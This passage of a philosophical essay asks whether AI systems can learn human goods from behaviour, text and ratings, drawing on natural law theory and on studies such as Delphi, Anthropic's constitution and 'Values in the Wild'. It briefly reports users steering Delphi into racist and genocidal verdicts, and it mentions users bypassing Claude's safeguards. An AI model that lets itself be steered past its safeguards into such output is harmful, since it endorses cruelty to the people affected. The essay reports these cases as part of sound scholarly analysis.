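5. That premise is false, because people cheat, and whole societies have practiced slavery.
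6. Designers therefore need ethical principles that they can justify in some other way.

The second step is a version of Hume's law. Kim and colleagues also think the premise in the fourth step is self-defeating, because people don't want to hold all the values they observe in one another.

Designers who want to keep bad behavior out of the data must first judge which behavior is bad. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching well-behaved pedestrians. They suggest it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. If engineers choose a quieter street because people behave better there, the wheelchair's behavior depends on the engineers' ethics as well as on its observations.

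This argument is sound against anyone who thinks that data can replace ethics. It is weaker against more careful designers, who may adopt the premise that machines ought to help people get what they would want after reflection, within limits that protect others. The fact that people cheat doesn't refute that premise. Kim and colleagues have shown that these designers need to defend it, and that they can't do so by observing more behavior.

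The normative gap that Kim and colleagues describe is different from the identification gap in Nora's phone log, and engineers could close either one without closing the other. The log doesn't determine what she values, which is a question about her psychology. Even if a perfect brain scan showed that she prefers scrolling, we still wouldn't know whether scrolling is good for her. Nor would knowing that reading is better for her tell us that she prefers it.

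Armstrong and Mindermann blur this distinction when they describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem. If a reward function is what a person actually cares about, failing to infer it from her behavior is more like failing to infer a disease from its symptoms. But the confusion is partly excusable, because to separate her values from her mistakes, an observer must decide what counts as a mistake, and that involves judging how a reasonable person would act. Even the psychological question may therefore require a normative premise, though a different one from the premise that her values are worth serving.

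### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that they often agree in these judgments. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A follower of Grisez could argue that some of these are the first principles of practical reason, which no one derives from facts. The agreement doesn't establish this, because evolution might have given everyone the same guesses about other people. Those guesses could reliably help people find food or allies without being insights into what is good.

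Both groups of Thomists can reject the explanation that Nora tends to choose what she values less, because they accept Aquinas's principle that every agent acts for an end that appears good in some way. This principle is a substantial assumption about human action, and neither the phone log nor a preference for simple explanations could rule out that explanation. But the principle doesn't settle whether Nora prefers scrolling or has a strong habit, because scrolling may well appear good to her when she picks up the phone.

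A traditional Thomist could settle the rest with an account of proper human functioning. If the mind is by nature directed toward understanding, and an hour of the feed leaves Nora with nothing she can recall, the Thomist has a reason to think that reading is better for her. This addresses the normative gap, but bridging the identification gap also requires the premise that people on the whole value what completes them. That premise may be a sensible starting point, but it is only a guess about any particular person, since people who know that smoking harms them still enjoy it.

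A designer who follows Grisez and Finnis would start from goods that she already grasps. She knows why knowledge and friendship are worth pursuing, so she can ask what each activity offers. A novel may offer aesthetic experience, while the feed may offer Nora news of her friends. If the designer can find no good that an hour of scrolling serves, she has some reason to suspect that it is just habit. But she may mistake her own tastes for insight and classify pleasures she doesn't share as habit.

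Her theory also conflicts with the equation. The model puts scrolling and reading on a single scale, and d measures how much more one is worth than the other. Finnis denies that instances of different basic goods can be measured against each other in this way. If Nora is choosing between friendship and knowledge, he can accept d as a measure of her priorities, which may reasonably differ from her neighbor's, but not of which activity is better. Traditional Thomists who rank the goods have less trouble with a common scale, but they would first have to agree on the ranking.

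Kim and colleagues propose a third source, the logic of action, from which they try to derive ethical principles. Like the new natural law theorists, they hold that some values, such as health, need no deeper value to support them. But their list also includes honesty and fairness, which Grisez would treat as moral requirements and not as basic goods. One principle requires that a person's reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does. Stealing a watch because one can get away with it fails this requirement, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. But the principle doesn't settle how Nora should spend her evenings, because everyone could scroll, or everyone could read, without defeating anyone's purpose. Another principle, to maximize utility, would apply to her, but only after someone has decided what is worth having.

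Whichever assumption the designer adopts, she would learn more by asking Nora why she scrolls than by studying another month of the log. The same log entries could reflect a reason for scrolling, such as "My sister posts there," or a habit, such as "I can't seem to stop."

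## Machines that learn values from text and human judgments

Nora's phone log can't record why she scrolls, but she might explain why in a message to a friend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from what people have written, which includes their reasons for what they do.

### Prediction, ratings and principles

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives part of a passage and estimates which word comes next, and training adjusts the model to make the right word more likely. Nobody tells it that cruelty is bad, but it can't predict how a novel or an advice column continues without learning what people praise and condemn, and why. It also learns the opinions of misers and swindlers this way.

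Suppose a student asks whether she should leave university to look after her sick father. A model trained only on text would continue her question the way such questions usually continue, which might be kind or cruel. Developers therefore also train it on human ratings. Paid raters choose the better of two replies, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly. If raters prefer replies that ask whether anyone else could help the father, the chatbot will ask this more often. Like the phone log, the ratings record people's choices but not their reasons.

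Developers can also train a model on written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content directly shapes Claude's behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that during training the model criticizes and revises its own replies according to the principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to produce artificial training data and to rank responses, work that human raters would otherwise do. The current approach also tries to teach reasons. A company spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

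OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and caring for those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company admits that its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the document philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach much about hard cases.

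None of OpenAI's five values is a basic good in Grisez's sense. They describe how a good assistant behaves and mostly leave the choice of ends to the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's aim of helping people "pursue what matters to them". The student can decide whether her degree or her father matters more. But to reply usefully, the model has to show some understanding of what she would lose either way, and for that it depends on what people have written about degrees and fathers.

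### What text adds to a record of behavior

Text contains claims about what is good, along with people's reasons for them and other people's objections. A record of the student's movements would show that she left university. In her letters, she might also explain that she could not have lived with herself if she had stayed, mention that her aunt called her a fool, and write ten years later that she now thinks her aunt was right.

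Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a ranking of someone's preferences leaves out the reasons for them. It can show that a man puts his health first, but not that he does so to be there for his children. Grisez's method of finding basic goods needs these reasons, because it works by asking why a person wants something.

Text also changes how Hume's law applies. Kim and colleagues argued that a record of behavior contains only descriptive statements, whereas any library is full of statements about what people ought to do. However, what the model has is evidence that people wrote these statements. It still has to get from "people say this is good" to "this is good". For friendship, the argument might run:

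1. A great many people have written that friendship is worth having for its own sake.
2. When many people who are in a position to know something agree about it, they are probably right.
3. People are in a position to know whether friendship is worth having.
4. Friendship is therefore probably worth having.

This is an argument from testimony, the kind people rely on all the time, as when someone who has never been to Peru believes that Lima exists. The doubtful part is the claim that people are in a position to know what is good, because nobody could check their reliability on that question without already having some view about which things are good. A patient can test a doctor's advice by seeing whether he gets better, but any test of whether people are right to admire friendship already involves valuing something.

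Both groups of Thomists can support the claim. Grisez would say that people have had the practical insight, and a traditional Thomist would say that they have at least a rough knowledge of their own nature. Either theory would give the machine a reason to trust people about friendship, just as the zoologist could trust the octopuses about activities she couldn't share. But neither theory implies that people are reliable about everything they praise.

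The text also contains much that isn't testimony about the good. Edelman and colleagues point out that a slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered position or only show which side someone is on. They also think that short written principles give a model too little to reason with. In their example, a system has instructions to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, but refusing would help her learn. They conclude that a model with only the word "helpful" has no reliable way to choose. They report no experiment on this, and a model that has read thousands of discussions of cheating can draw on more than that word. But the example shows that helpfulness is not a final reason for acting, because one still has to ask what the help is for.

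### Predicting moral judgments

The most thorough attempt to learn morality from people's verdicts is Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgments, which came mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi gives a verdict on a short description of a situation. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

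Delphi's verdicts matched the participants' judgments 92.8 percent of the time on situations it was not trained on. GPT-4, a general-purpose model released in 2023, matched them 79.5 percent of the time when given no examples. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the judgments, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned much of the participants' morality from its earlier training.

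Critics quickly found odd results in the 2021 public version of Delphi. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Someone who had thought about what presents are for would probably have objected to a smaller amount. Visitors also got Delphi to produce racist and sexist verdicts and to approve of genocide, and the site added a disclaimer within days.

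To measure Delphi's bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 percent of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, its answers contradicted only 0.2 percent.

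The difference between these two figures bears on Hume's question. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about justice or a report of how the world treats the poor, and someone who reads it as a report might well deny it. Adding "should" removes the ambiguity. Delphi had apparently learned to distinguish people's ideals from their practices, which it could not have learned from a record of practices alone.

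Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive and say that they did not design it to prescribe "moral truth". They follow the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find moral principles by collecting many people's judgments of particular cases. They favor this approach partly because learning from examples relies less on researchers' own values. Yet they measured bias by assuming that everyone should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That assumption is a good one, but they did not get it from the 1.7 million judgments used to train Delphi. Rawls later held that general principles must sometimes correct people's judgments of cases.

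Delphi's developers tried two such corrections. First, they collected 78,131 questions that people had put to the public version, most of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid people to correct the verdicts. Training on the corrected verdicts reduced disagreement with the rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Second, they combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used a program to search for the verdict that best fitted both. This raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on deliberately provocative questions but lowered it by 2.0 percent on ordinary ones. The loss is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with the participants, so a rule that correctly overruled a common prejudice would lower the score.

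### The values a chatbot expresses

Delphi gave verdicts on request, but most people use chatbots for other things. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, looked for the values that appear in such conversations. They took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on interpretation than on fact. To protect users' privacy, they had a version of Claude read the conversations and name the considerations that seemed to guide each reply. For example, if a user complained about her job and the reply suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

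They found 3,307 distinct values, and the most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). These are the virtues of a good employee, and an employee who was asked why she values clarity would name something else that it serves, so clarity isn't a basic good by Grisez's procedure. Values closer to those on his list appeared mostly in particular settings, such as "mutual respect" in relationship advice.

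The researchers also classified how the replies treated the user's own values. Replies supported these values in 42.7 percent of the conversations, redirected the user toward another way of looking at the matter in 6.6 percent, and resisted the user's values in 5.4 percent. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted something harmful and expressed values such as "rule-breaking". When a user had expressed a value and the reply was supportive, the reply expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

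Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 percent of the labels they checked, but the model that assigned the labels was trained by Anthropic to be helpful and may label replies as helpful too often. The conversations also come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. Even with perfect labels, the study would show which values guide the replies, not whether those values are right. The researchers needed a prior view of which values Claude should express to recognize the very rare values "dominance" and "amorality" as signs that users had bypassed its safeguards.

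### Asking people for the values behind their answers

Another way to learn values is to interview people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account.

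They define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is "not merely instrumental", following the philosopher Charles Taylor. Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend. She wants a place that is open at the time and intimate enough for a real conversation. The intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she cares about, while being open is only a practical requirement.

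If a participant offered a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule was meant to make possible. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by a value, or about someone they admired for it. It then wrote a card listing what a person with that value pays attention to, and the participant could edit the card. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card.

The question about the good behind a rule is very close to Grisez's "why?". Both lead people from a rule to its purpose and leave out whatever is only useful. But Grisez would trace the woman's wish for a quiet restaurant to friendship and stop there. The interview would go on to cover what she pays attention to when she is being a good friend, and might record that she looks for moments when the other person wants to say more. This is why three questions could produce 85 values while Grisez needs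 only seven categories for the whole of life. The cards describe ways of pursuing goods, and a chatbot can follow them much more easily than the word "friendship".

The interview can also miss a good that the participant started with. A participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" is presumably thinking of the life of the unborn child, and a few questions in Grisez's style would lead to the good of life. But the interview question is how to reply to the girl, and one value that emerged on the conservative side was helping her find people with more wisdom and experience. Someone who supports abortion rights could easily accept that. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts between values are often illusory because slogans conceal values that people share. That is sometimes true, but people may also agree here because the question no longer concerns what they disagree about.

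To connect the values, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They call the result, which has 100 arrows, a moral graph. To find the wisest values, they used the method Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight if the values pointing to it also rank highly. In this ranking, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging because the system was not designed to treat these women as experts, but the result covers only one value on one question.

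Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place. This is less impressive because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may therefore have been responding to a persuasive story, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the earlier study, warn more generally that it is hard to distinguish what users really want from what a model suggested and they accepted.

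Their 2025 paper builds on the moral graph but reports no new experiment. They call for "thick" models of value, which would record how values support and correct one another, and concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. Anyone using these models, as with the graph, would need a reason to believe that what people consider wiser is in fact wiser.

### A list supplied in advance

Developers could instead decide which values are fundamental before training. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) proposed five such values and observed that all five appear in one passage of Aquinas. Their closest matches are easy to find in his article on the precepts.

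| Hou and Green's value | Why they think people need it | Nearest inclination in Aquinas |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Without human beings, nobody would value anything | To stay in existence |
| Sustainable intergenerational existence | People die and need successors | The union of male and female |
| Society | Nobody can survive alone | To live in society |
| Education | Culture has to replace instinct | The raising of offspring |
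| Truth | Beliefs must be true enough to live by | To know the truth about God |

They defend the list by arguing that denying it leads to absurdity. If people chose the opposite of any of these values, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Valuing extinction would therefore mean valuing the end of all valuing.

This argument resembles Finnis's argument that denying the good of knowledge is self-defeating, but it is weaker. Finnis's skeptic contradicts something he accepts by arguing, whereas someone who thinks it would be better if humanity ended can consistently value that outcome now, even though nobody will be there to value it later. This argument shows that the five conditions are necessary for human life to continue, and it convinces only people who already think that human life should continue.

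It also changes what the goods are. Aquinas places the inclination to know the truth in the highest rank, and Grisez holds that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Hou and Green's argument supports truth only to the extent that people need it to survive, and a species could survive for a very long time without astronomy. They say the five values could be the foundation of human flourishing if people interpreted them more generously, but the argument from extinction can't support that interpretation.

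Hou and Green recognize that their values are too abstract for training a model and that organizations would have to turn them into more specific principles. They also made a fair complaint that nobody had said what a model should be helpful or harmless with respect to, although the principles in use at the time were helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers' documents have since become much more detailed, but OpenAI's five values still don't answer this. The 2026 Spec, as Newsroom America summarizes it, explains minimizing harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences, but knowing which consequences are harmful requires some idea of what is good for people.

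### When a whole society is wrong

A model trained on text and human judgments can learn only what people think, and whole societies have been wrong. Two articles after his list of precepts, Aquinas says that the first principles of natural law are the same for everyone, but that people can go wrong about more detailed conclusions when passion or bad habit corrupts their reason. His example is that the Germans once did not consider theft wrong.

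Aquinas took the example from Julius Caesar, whose account in *The Gallic War* is more limited. Caesar says the Germans saw no disgrace in raids outside their own tribe's borders and defended the raids as a way to train young men and keep them from idleness. He also says they thought it wrong to harm a guest, and that they shared their houses and food with anyone who came.

Suppose those Germans had written as much as people do now, and engineers had trained a model only on their text and had them rate its replies. A system like Delphi would label a raid on the next valley as good, and it would reproduce the mistake more faithfully as it became more accurate. Adding "should" to the question exposed a gap between what Americans believe and how the poor actually live, but it wouldn't help much here because the Germans were living by their beliefs.

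Interviews might not help either. If an interviewer asked a German what good the raids make possible, he would say courage. Most of his neighbors might then agree that a young man who starts out raiding for cattle and comes to raid for courage has grown wiser. The resulting moral graph would contain a more refined ethics of raiding but no objection to the raids. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their method is "limited by the extent of human moral progress and wisdom". Interviewing the people in the next valley, who know what it is like to lose a winter's grain, might change the result, but someone would first have to decide that their views count.

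The model would do better to look for conflicts within the text. Edelman and colleagues say that the rejection of slavery was progress, and not just a change of preference, because more general moral principles supported it. The Germans' treatment of guests could similarly support rejecting robbery. If a stranger's hunger matters when he is at the door, it is hard to see why it stops mattering when he is in his own village. A model could detect this conflict from the text alone. But consistency alone doesn't determine which custom to give up, since the Germans could also become consistent by robbing their guests.

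New natural law theorists can say that raiding is the custom at fault, not hospitality. On their view, the Germans have not missed any basic good. The Germans care about their own families' lives and health, and a person who understands why these are worth protecting sees that they are worth protecting in anybody. Raiding conflicts with this insight, while hospitality fits it. The model would therefore find the right starting points throughout the Germans' writing, even if no German had ever condemned a raid. It would still need a moral principle against unfairly favoring one's own side, since seeing that the villagers' grain matters to them does not by itself show that nobody may take it. And if the Germans wrote only about the good of German lives, the model would have to learn from another source that the reasons for protecting those lives apply to everyone.

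A traditional Thomist would have the model compare the two peoples. The Germans' stories would show that the villagers store food, mourn their dead and starve after a bad raid, so whatever completes a German presumably completes a villager too. This approach has the practical advantage of relying on facts that are hard to keep out of the record. Raiders may describe their victims as little better than cattle, but they also trade with them and marry them. But the Germans believe that raiding develops courage, which also completes human beings. To answer them, the model would need to have learned that courage of this kind doesn't make up for the harm it does to a person's capacity to live with others. A ranking of goods learned from the Germans' praise of warriors would probably get this wrong.

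Hou and Green's list would not reveal the mistake, because raiding doesn't threaten the human species. People raided one another for thousands of years while surviving, bringing up children and teaching them what they knew, and the Germans even counted the raids as education.

Real models learn from the writings of many societies, most of which condemn theft, so the German view would stand out as unusual. This helps, but only against errors that most writers don't share. For much of history, far more people wrote as though slavery were normal than argued against it.

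Machidon (2024), in *Upholding human dignity in AI*, objects for this kind of reason to basing AI's values on consensus. He is responding to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who thinks the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than the "true" ones. Machidon draws on the theologian Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, to argue that a majority can't settle what is true about human dignity. He also cites a review of 200 documents on AI ethics and governance, only 6 percent of which mentioned children's rights. The other documents did not necessarily reject those rights, but the figure shows how easily a consensus can overlook people who take no part in forming it.

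A developer could write a principle of equal human dignity into a model's constitution, and a model that followed it would condemn the raids regardless of what the Germans had written. The correction would come from the developer's insight, and German developers would have written a different constitution.

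## Whether an observer without human inclinations can know human goods

Grisez thinks people need experiences such as being hungry, having friends and wanting to stay alive before they can see that life or friendship is worth pursuing. A developer who writes a principle of human dignity into a chatbot's constitution has had such experiences. Traditional Thomists, by contrast, hold that studying human nature can show what completes a human being, and an outsider can study human nature. Their account therefore seems to allow an observer with none of our inclinations to learn what is good for us.

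### Deciding and studying

A woman of fifty is wondering whether to take up the violin, and a psychologist is interviewing her for a study of adults who learn instruments. They may consider the same facts: she has loved string quartets since childhood, she has an hour free each evening, and she gave up the piano after a year. She uses these facts to decide what to do, while the psychologist uses them to reach a finding.

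A psychologist who asks why a woman bought a violin is asking a different question from the woman who asks whether to buy it, though the woman could ask either one about herself. Grisez drew this distinction in 1965. He wrote that looking at our tendencies in "a purely theoretical frame of mind" shows only that we have them, but when we ask what to do, their objects become our objectives. He adds that people can also theorize about goods themselves, and that they then reason from the principle that agents necessarily act for ends, rather than the principle that good is to be pursued. Using the principle about ends, the psychologist could explain why the woman bought the violin without having any view on whether she should have.

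Grisez thinks that someone studying the world can find more than bare facts. He says we can conclude from the weather and what we know about plants that the roses ought to be blooming soon, and an engineer can deduce that titanium ought to be useful in a supersonic aircraft. He compares a tendency to the solubility of a spoonful of sugar held over a cup of coffee, which the sugar has now although it refers to something that hasn't happened yet. A student of human nature could likewise discover real tendencies toward ends. Grisez denies only that anyone can learn what to do from such discoveries.

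Grisez ties practical knowledge to inclination because reason has to direct people toward something they can act for, and people can't act for something unless one of their inclinations gives them an affinity for it. This is a claim about the person deciding, so it doesn't follow that we must share others' inclinations to know what is good for them. A zookeeper knows that a tortoise needs a heat lamp without being inclined to use one herself. Grisez could call her knowledge theoretical, but it is still knowledge of what is good for tortoises.

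Oderberg calls the approach of Grisez and Finnis agent-centered because it starts from people's reasons for acting. He calls his own world-centered because it starts from the natures of things, nonhuman as well as human. In *Estructura y contenido del bien*, he describes the two as complementary and gives the agent-centered approach a fundamental place in natural law theory, but he thinks relying on it alone makes natural law too subjective.

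Oderberg finds a similar reliance on first-person experience in Maritain, even though Maritain based natural law on the human essence. Maritain thought people know the natural law through their inclinations, by a kind of sympathy he called connatural knowledge. He described the intellect as listening to an "inner melody" produced by a person's lasting tendencies. Oderberg replies that nobody can hear another person's melody. Yet Aristotle and Aquinas constantly make claims about everyone, such as that all people desire to know and that nobody would want to live without friends. They must have learned this partly by observing other people. But both examples are about what people want, which Grisez agrees an observer can discover.

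### An observer that has read everything

Suppose an intelligent observer has read everything humans have written but has never been hungry, lonely, frightened or bored, and reads only because someone set it the task. Grisez and Oderberg do not discuss such a case, but what they and their allies say about people suggests how each side would answer. The table applies both accounts to three things the observer might know about knowledge.

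| What the observer might know | New natural law account | Traditional account |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings pursue knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge completes human beings | Only by relying on people who already see that it is good | Yes, if it understands what the human intellect is and what it is for |
| Knowledge is to be pursued | It can know that people judge this, but can't make the judgment as they do | Yes, as a truth about human beings |

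The observer could read the letters of mathematicians who stayed up all night over a proof and learn that people pursue knowledge, without having to judge whether this was a good use of their time.

Both sides think that knowledge completes human beings, but they disagree about how an observer could find this out. A traditional Thomist would tell the observer to study what the human mind is directed toward. On Finnis's view, an observer without practical knowledge of the goods would see people developing many capacities, including lock-picking, and would have trouble telling which ones complete a person.

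The last row depends partly on what "know" means. Grisez writes that "for practical reason, to know is to prescribe", so practical knowledge belongs to someone whose own actions it could direct. The observer has no human life to direct and could only report that people direct theirs toward these goods. Traditional Thomists put the speculative truth first, and Long (2020), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights and the Negation of the Objective Priority*, criticizes Finnis for denying this priority. If they are right, an observer who understands that knowledge completes people already has the main premise, and need only add that good is to be pursued to conclude that people should pursue knowledge. Grisez could accept that this conclusion is true and still deny that it is practical knowledge. A person who wanted the observer's advice would care much less about this dispute than about whether the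 observer could tell real goods from the other things people pursue.

Knowledge may also be too easy a test. If every mind tries to understand whatever it encounters, as Jensen says the human mind does, an observer intelligent enough to read already shares one of our inclinations. Finnis likewise thinks that anyone who inquires seriously treats truth as worth having. The observer might therefore recognize the good of knowledge from its own case, but it has no inclination toward food, play or friendship from which to recognize those goods.

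### Data, essence and purpose

An essay on how to make AI beneficial, posted on an online forum in 2026, argues for a version of the traditional view in which human goods are discoverable facts about the kind of being a human is. This version would suit an observer without human inclinations, who could learn from biology, psychology and history that people need health, social bonds, meaningful work, learning and some control over their own lives. According to the essay, investigators can be wrong about these goods, as physicists can be wrong about physics, because the facts don't depend on what investigators believe. Preferences can't determine what is good for people, because people sometimes want what harms them.

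The essay supports this with examples of standards that nobody chose. A drawing of a triangle ought to have three sides because of what a triangle is, and a heart that fails to circulate blood is defective whatever anyone prefers. The triangle is a poor example, because its standard applies only if someone meant to draw a triangle, and a four-sided drawing may be an excellent square. The heart is a better example, since nobody has to decide that it should pump. One reader objected that organs rarely have a single function. Bones, for example, support the body, make blood cells and store calcium. The reply was that an organ's functions are real even when it has several, which is fair. But the observer would then have to identify every function of each human power and decide what to say when they conflict.

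Oderberg denies that anyone can read moral truths off a value-free list of facts. In his view, an accurate description of a living thing already includes how well it is functioning. Even with a complete record of human behavior, the observer would therefore still have to understand what a human being is and what human powers are for.

An observer without human inclinations could probably work out the human essence. It could see, without sharing people's desires, that reason helps to explain why they have courts, jokes and astronomy, while a lack of feathers explains almost nothing. That would give it grounds to prefer "rational animal" to "featherless biped", even though both descriptions would fit every person in the record about equally well. Oderberg also does not require a complete understanding of the essence.

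The Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on AI*, a white paper by Thomist philosophers, distinguishes this kind of knowledge from familiarity. Someone can live with another person for years, and know them well, without knowing what a human being is. Conversely, the observer might know what human beings are without being familiar with any. The Lyceum Institute denies that language models have such understanding, because it thinks they exploit statistical patterns in language without grasping anything universal. It bases this view on Aquinas's theory of the mind rather than on experiments. If it is right, a language model is not yet the intelligent observer in the example.

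Finding out what human powers are for would be harder. Oderberg suggests looking at the kind of object each power has. The power to know has a single kind of object, truth, so knowledge is a basic good. He leaves pleasure off the list because it accompanies the use of other powers, and so no human power is directed at pleasure as such.

An observer could follow this reasoning without ever having enjoyed anything. It could also accept Oderberg's conclusion that taking an aspirin makes sense only because a headache interferes with normal functioning. Most people with a headache just want it to stop hurting, but an observer that had never felt pain might miss this objection. In other cases, lacking human inclinations would help. An observer that had never craved cigarettes would never mistake the craving for a reason to smoke.

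Friendship is the hardest case for an observer without human inclinations. The observer would read that people who lose a close friend may sleep badly, neglect their work and weep for months. If it treated these reactions as malfunctions, it might advise people to keep their friendships shallow. It would also read that lonely people often have poorer health, but this would give it a reason to recommend friendship only as a means to health.

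A traditional Thomist would answer that human beings are social by nature, so friendship completes them and grief is a fitting response to losing it. But the record of people seeking company and suffering without it would look much the same if company were merely useful to them. The best evidence that it is more than useful is that people say they want their friends for the friends' own sake and would not give up having loved them to avoid the grief.

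### Taking people's word for it

An observer without human inclinations could believe what people say about human goods. Grisez's idea of self-evidence doesn't rule this out, because a person can accept on someone's word a truth that others see for themselves. For example, a pupil can believe a teacher who says that an angel does not fill a place, without seeing why this is true.

A woman born without a sense of smell could do well this way in a perfume shop. After years of reading reviews and listening to customers, she knows which perfumes suit a summer wedding and which ones people regret buying. Her advice may be better than that of a new colleague with an excellent sense of smell. But she can't judge the perfume in an unlabeled bottle until somebody else smells it for her.

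The observer would similarly give its best advice about things that many people have lived through and described. For example, it would have read about more marriages than any married person will ever see. It would be less reliable about things nobody has tried. Suppose a company invents a drug that ends grief within a day. A man offered the drug can imagine feeling nothing at his brother's funeral, and he may find that he doesn't want that. The observer would have to reason from older cases, such as mourners who drank to forget.

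This difference is one of degree, because people are often wrong about new things too, and have rejected inventions they later welcomed. The observer might also find the right answer in the older cases. If mourners have written for centuries that their grief was a way of staying loyal to the dead, the observer could work out that some of them would refuse the drug, and why. It would do worst where people had never written down their reasons, perhaps because they seemed too obvious.

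The observer would also have to decide between witnesses who disagree. A hermit may write that solitude is the best life, while an innkeeper writes that he could not bear it. Giving more weight to people who have tried both ways of living may not settle the matter, since people who join a religious sect and people who leave it may both say that they are better off. A human reader faces the same difficulty, but she can also compare what the witnesses say with what she has found worthwhile herself. If Grisez is right, that comparison draws on real insight into the goods. Otherwise, she may only be consulting her tastes, and the observer loses little by lacking them.

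Even if an observer without human inclinations learned all the human goods from testimony, this would not refute Grisez, because the people who testified had those inclinations and his account could still explain how they came to know the goods. It would not prove the traditional account either, because the observer would have relied on people's conclusions instead of deriving the goods from human nature. To derive them, it would have to work out that friendship is worth having for its own sake without relying on anyone who said so. The evidence about grief and loneliness suggests that this would be very difficult.

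### Theorems and bodies

If moral truths did not depend on human nature at all, an observer without human inclinations might be at no disadvantage in knowing them. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral knowledge to proving a theorem, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result if their proofs are correct. If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. She doesn't call it certain, because what the true values are and how anyone discovers them would remain open questions.

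This comparison fits duties better than human goods. A rule against deceiving other rational beings might hold for anyone who can reason, but friendship is good for people because of what people are like, and might not be good for a solitary animal such as an octopus. Nobody could prove that friendship is good for people without information about them. The observer might prove a conditional claim, such as that company is good for any creature with certain needs, and then check the record for whether humans have those needs. But it would still have to know that meeting those needs is good in itself and not just useful.

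Aquinas also compares the precepts of natural law to the starting points of proofs, which have no proofs of their own. Someone who fails to see a starting point therefore can't check a proof of it, as they could with a theorem they doubted. If Grisez is right that each good has its own starting point, Sekatskaya's comparison gives the observer no way to reach the starting points it can't see.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, gives a reason why an observer without human inclinations might not know human goods. Following Aquinas, the note distinguishes intellect, which grasps a truth directly, from reason, which argues from one truth to another. It says that human intelligence develops through sensation, emotion, social life and the circumstances of each moment. AI has no body and learns from large collections of data, including records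 of human experience. People can learn a great deal from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset, and the Vatican holds that no device working only with data can match such experiences.

The note is less clear about whether this limit is permanent. It says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for later systems to do so. But it also says that only the human being, not the machine, is in a relationship with truth and goodness, which sounds like a difference no improvement could remove.

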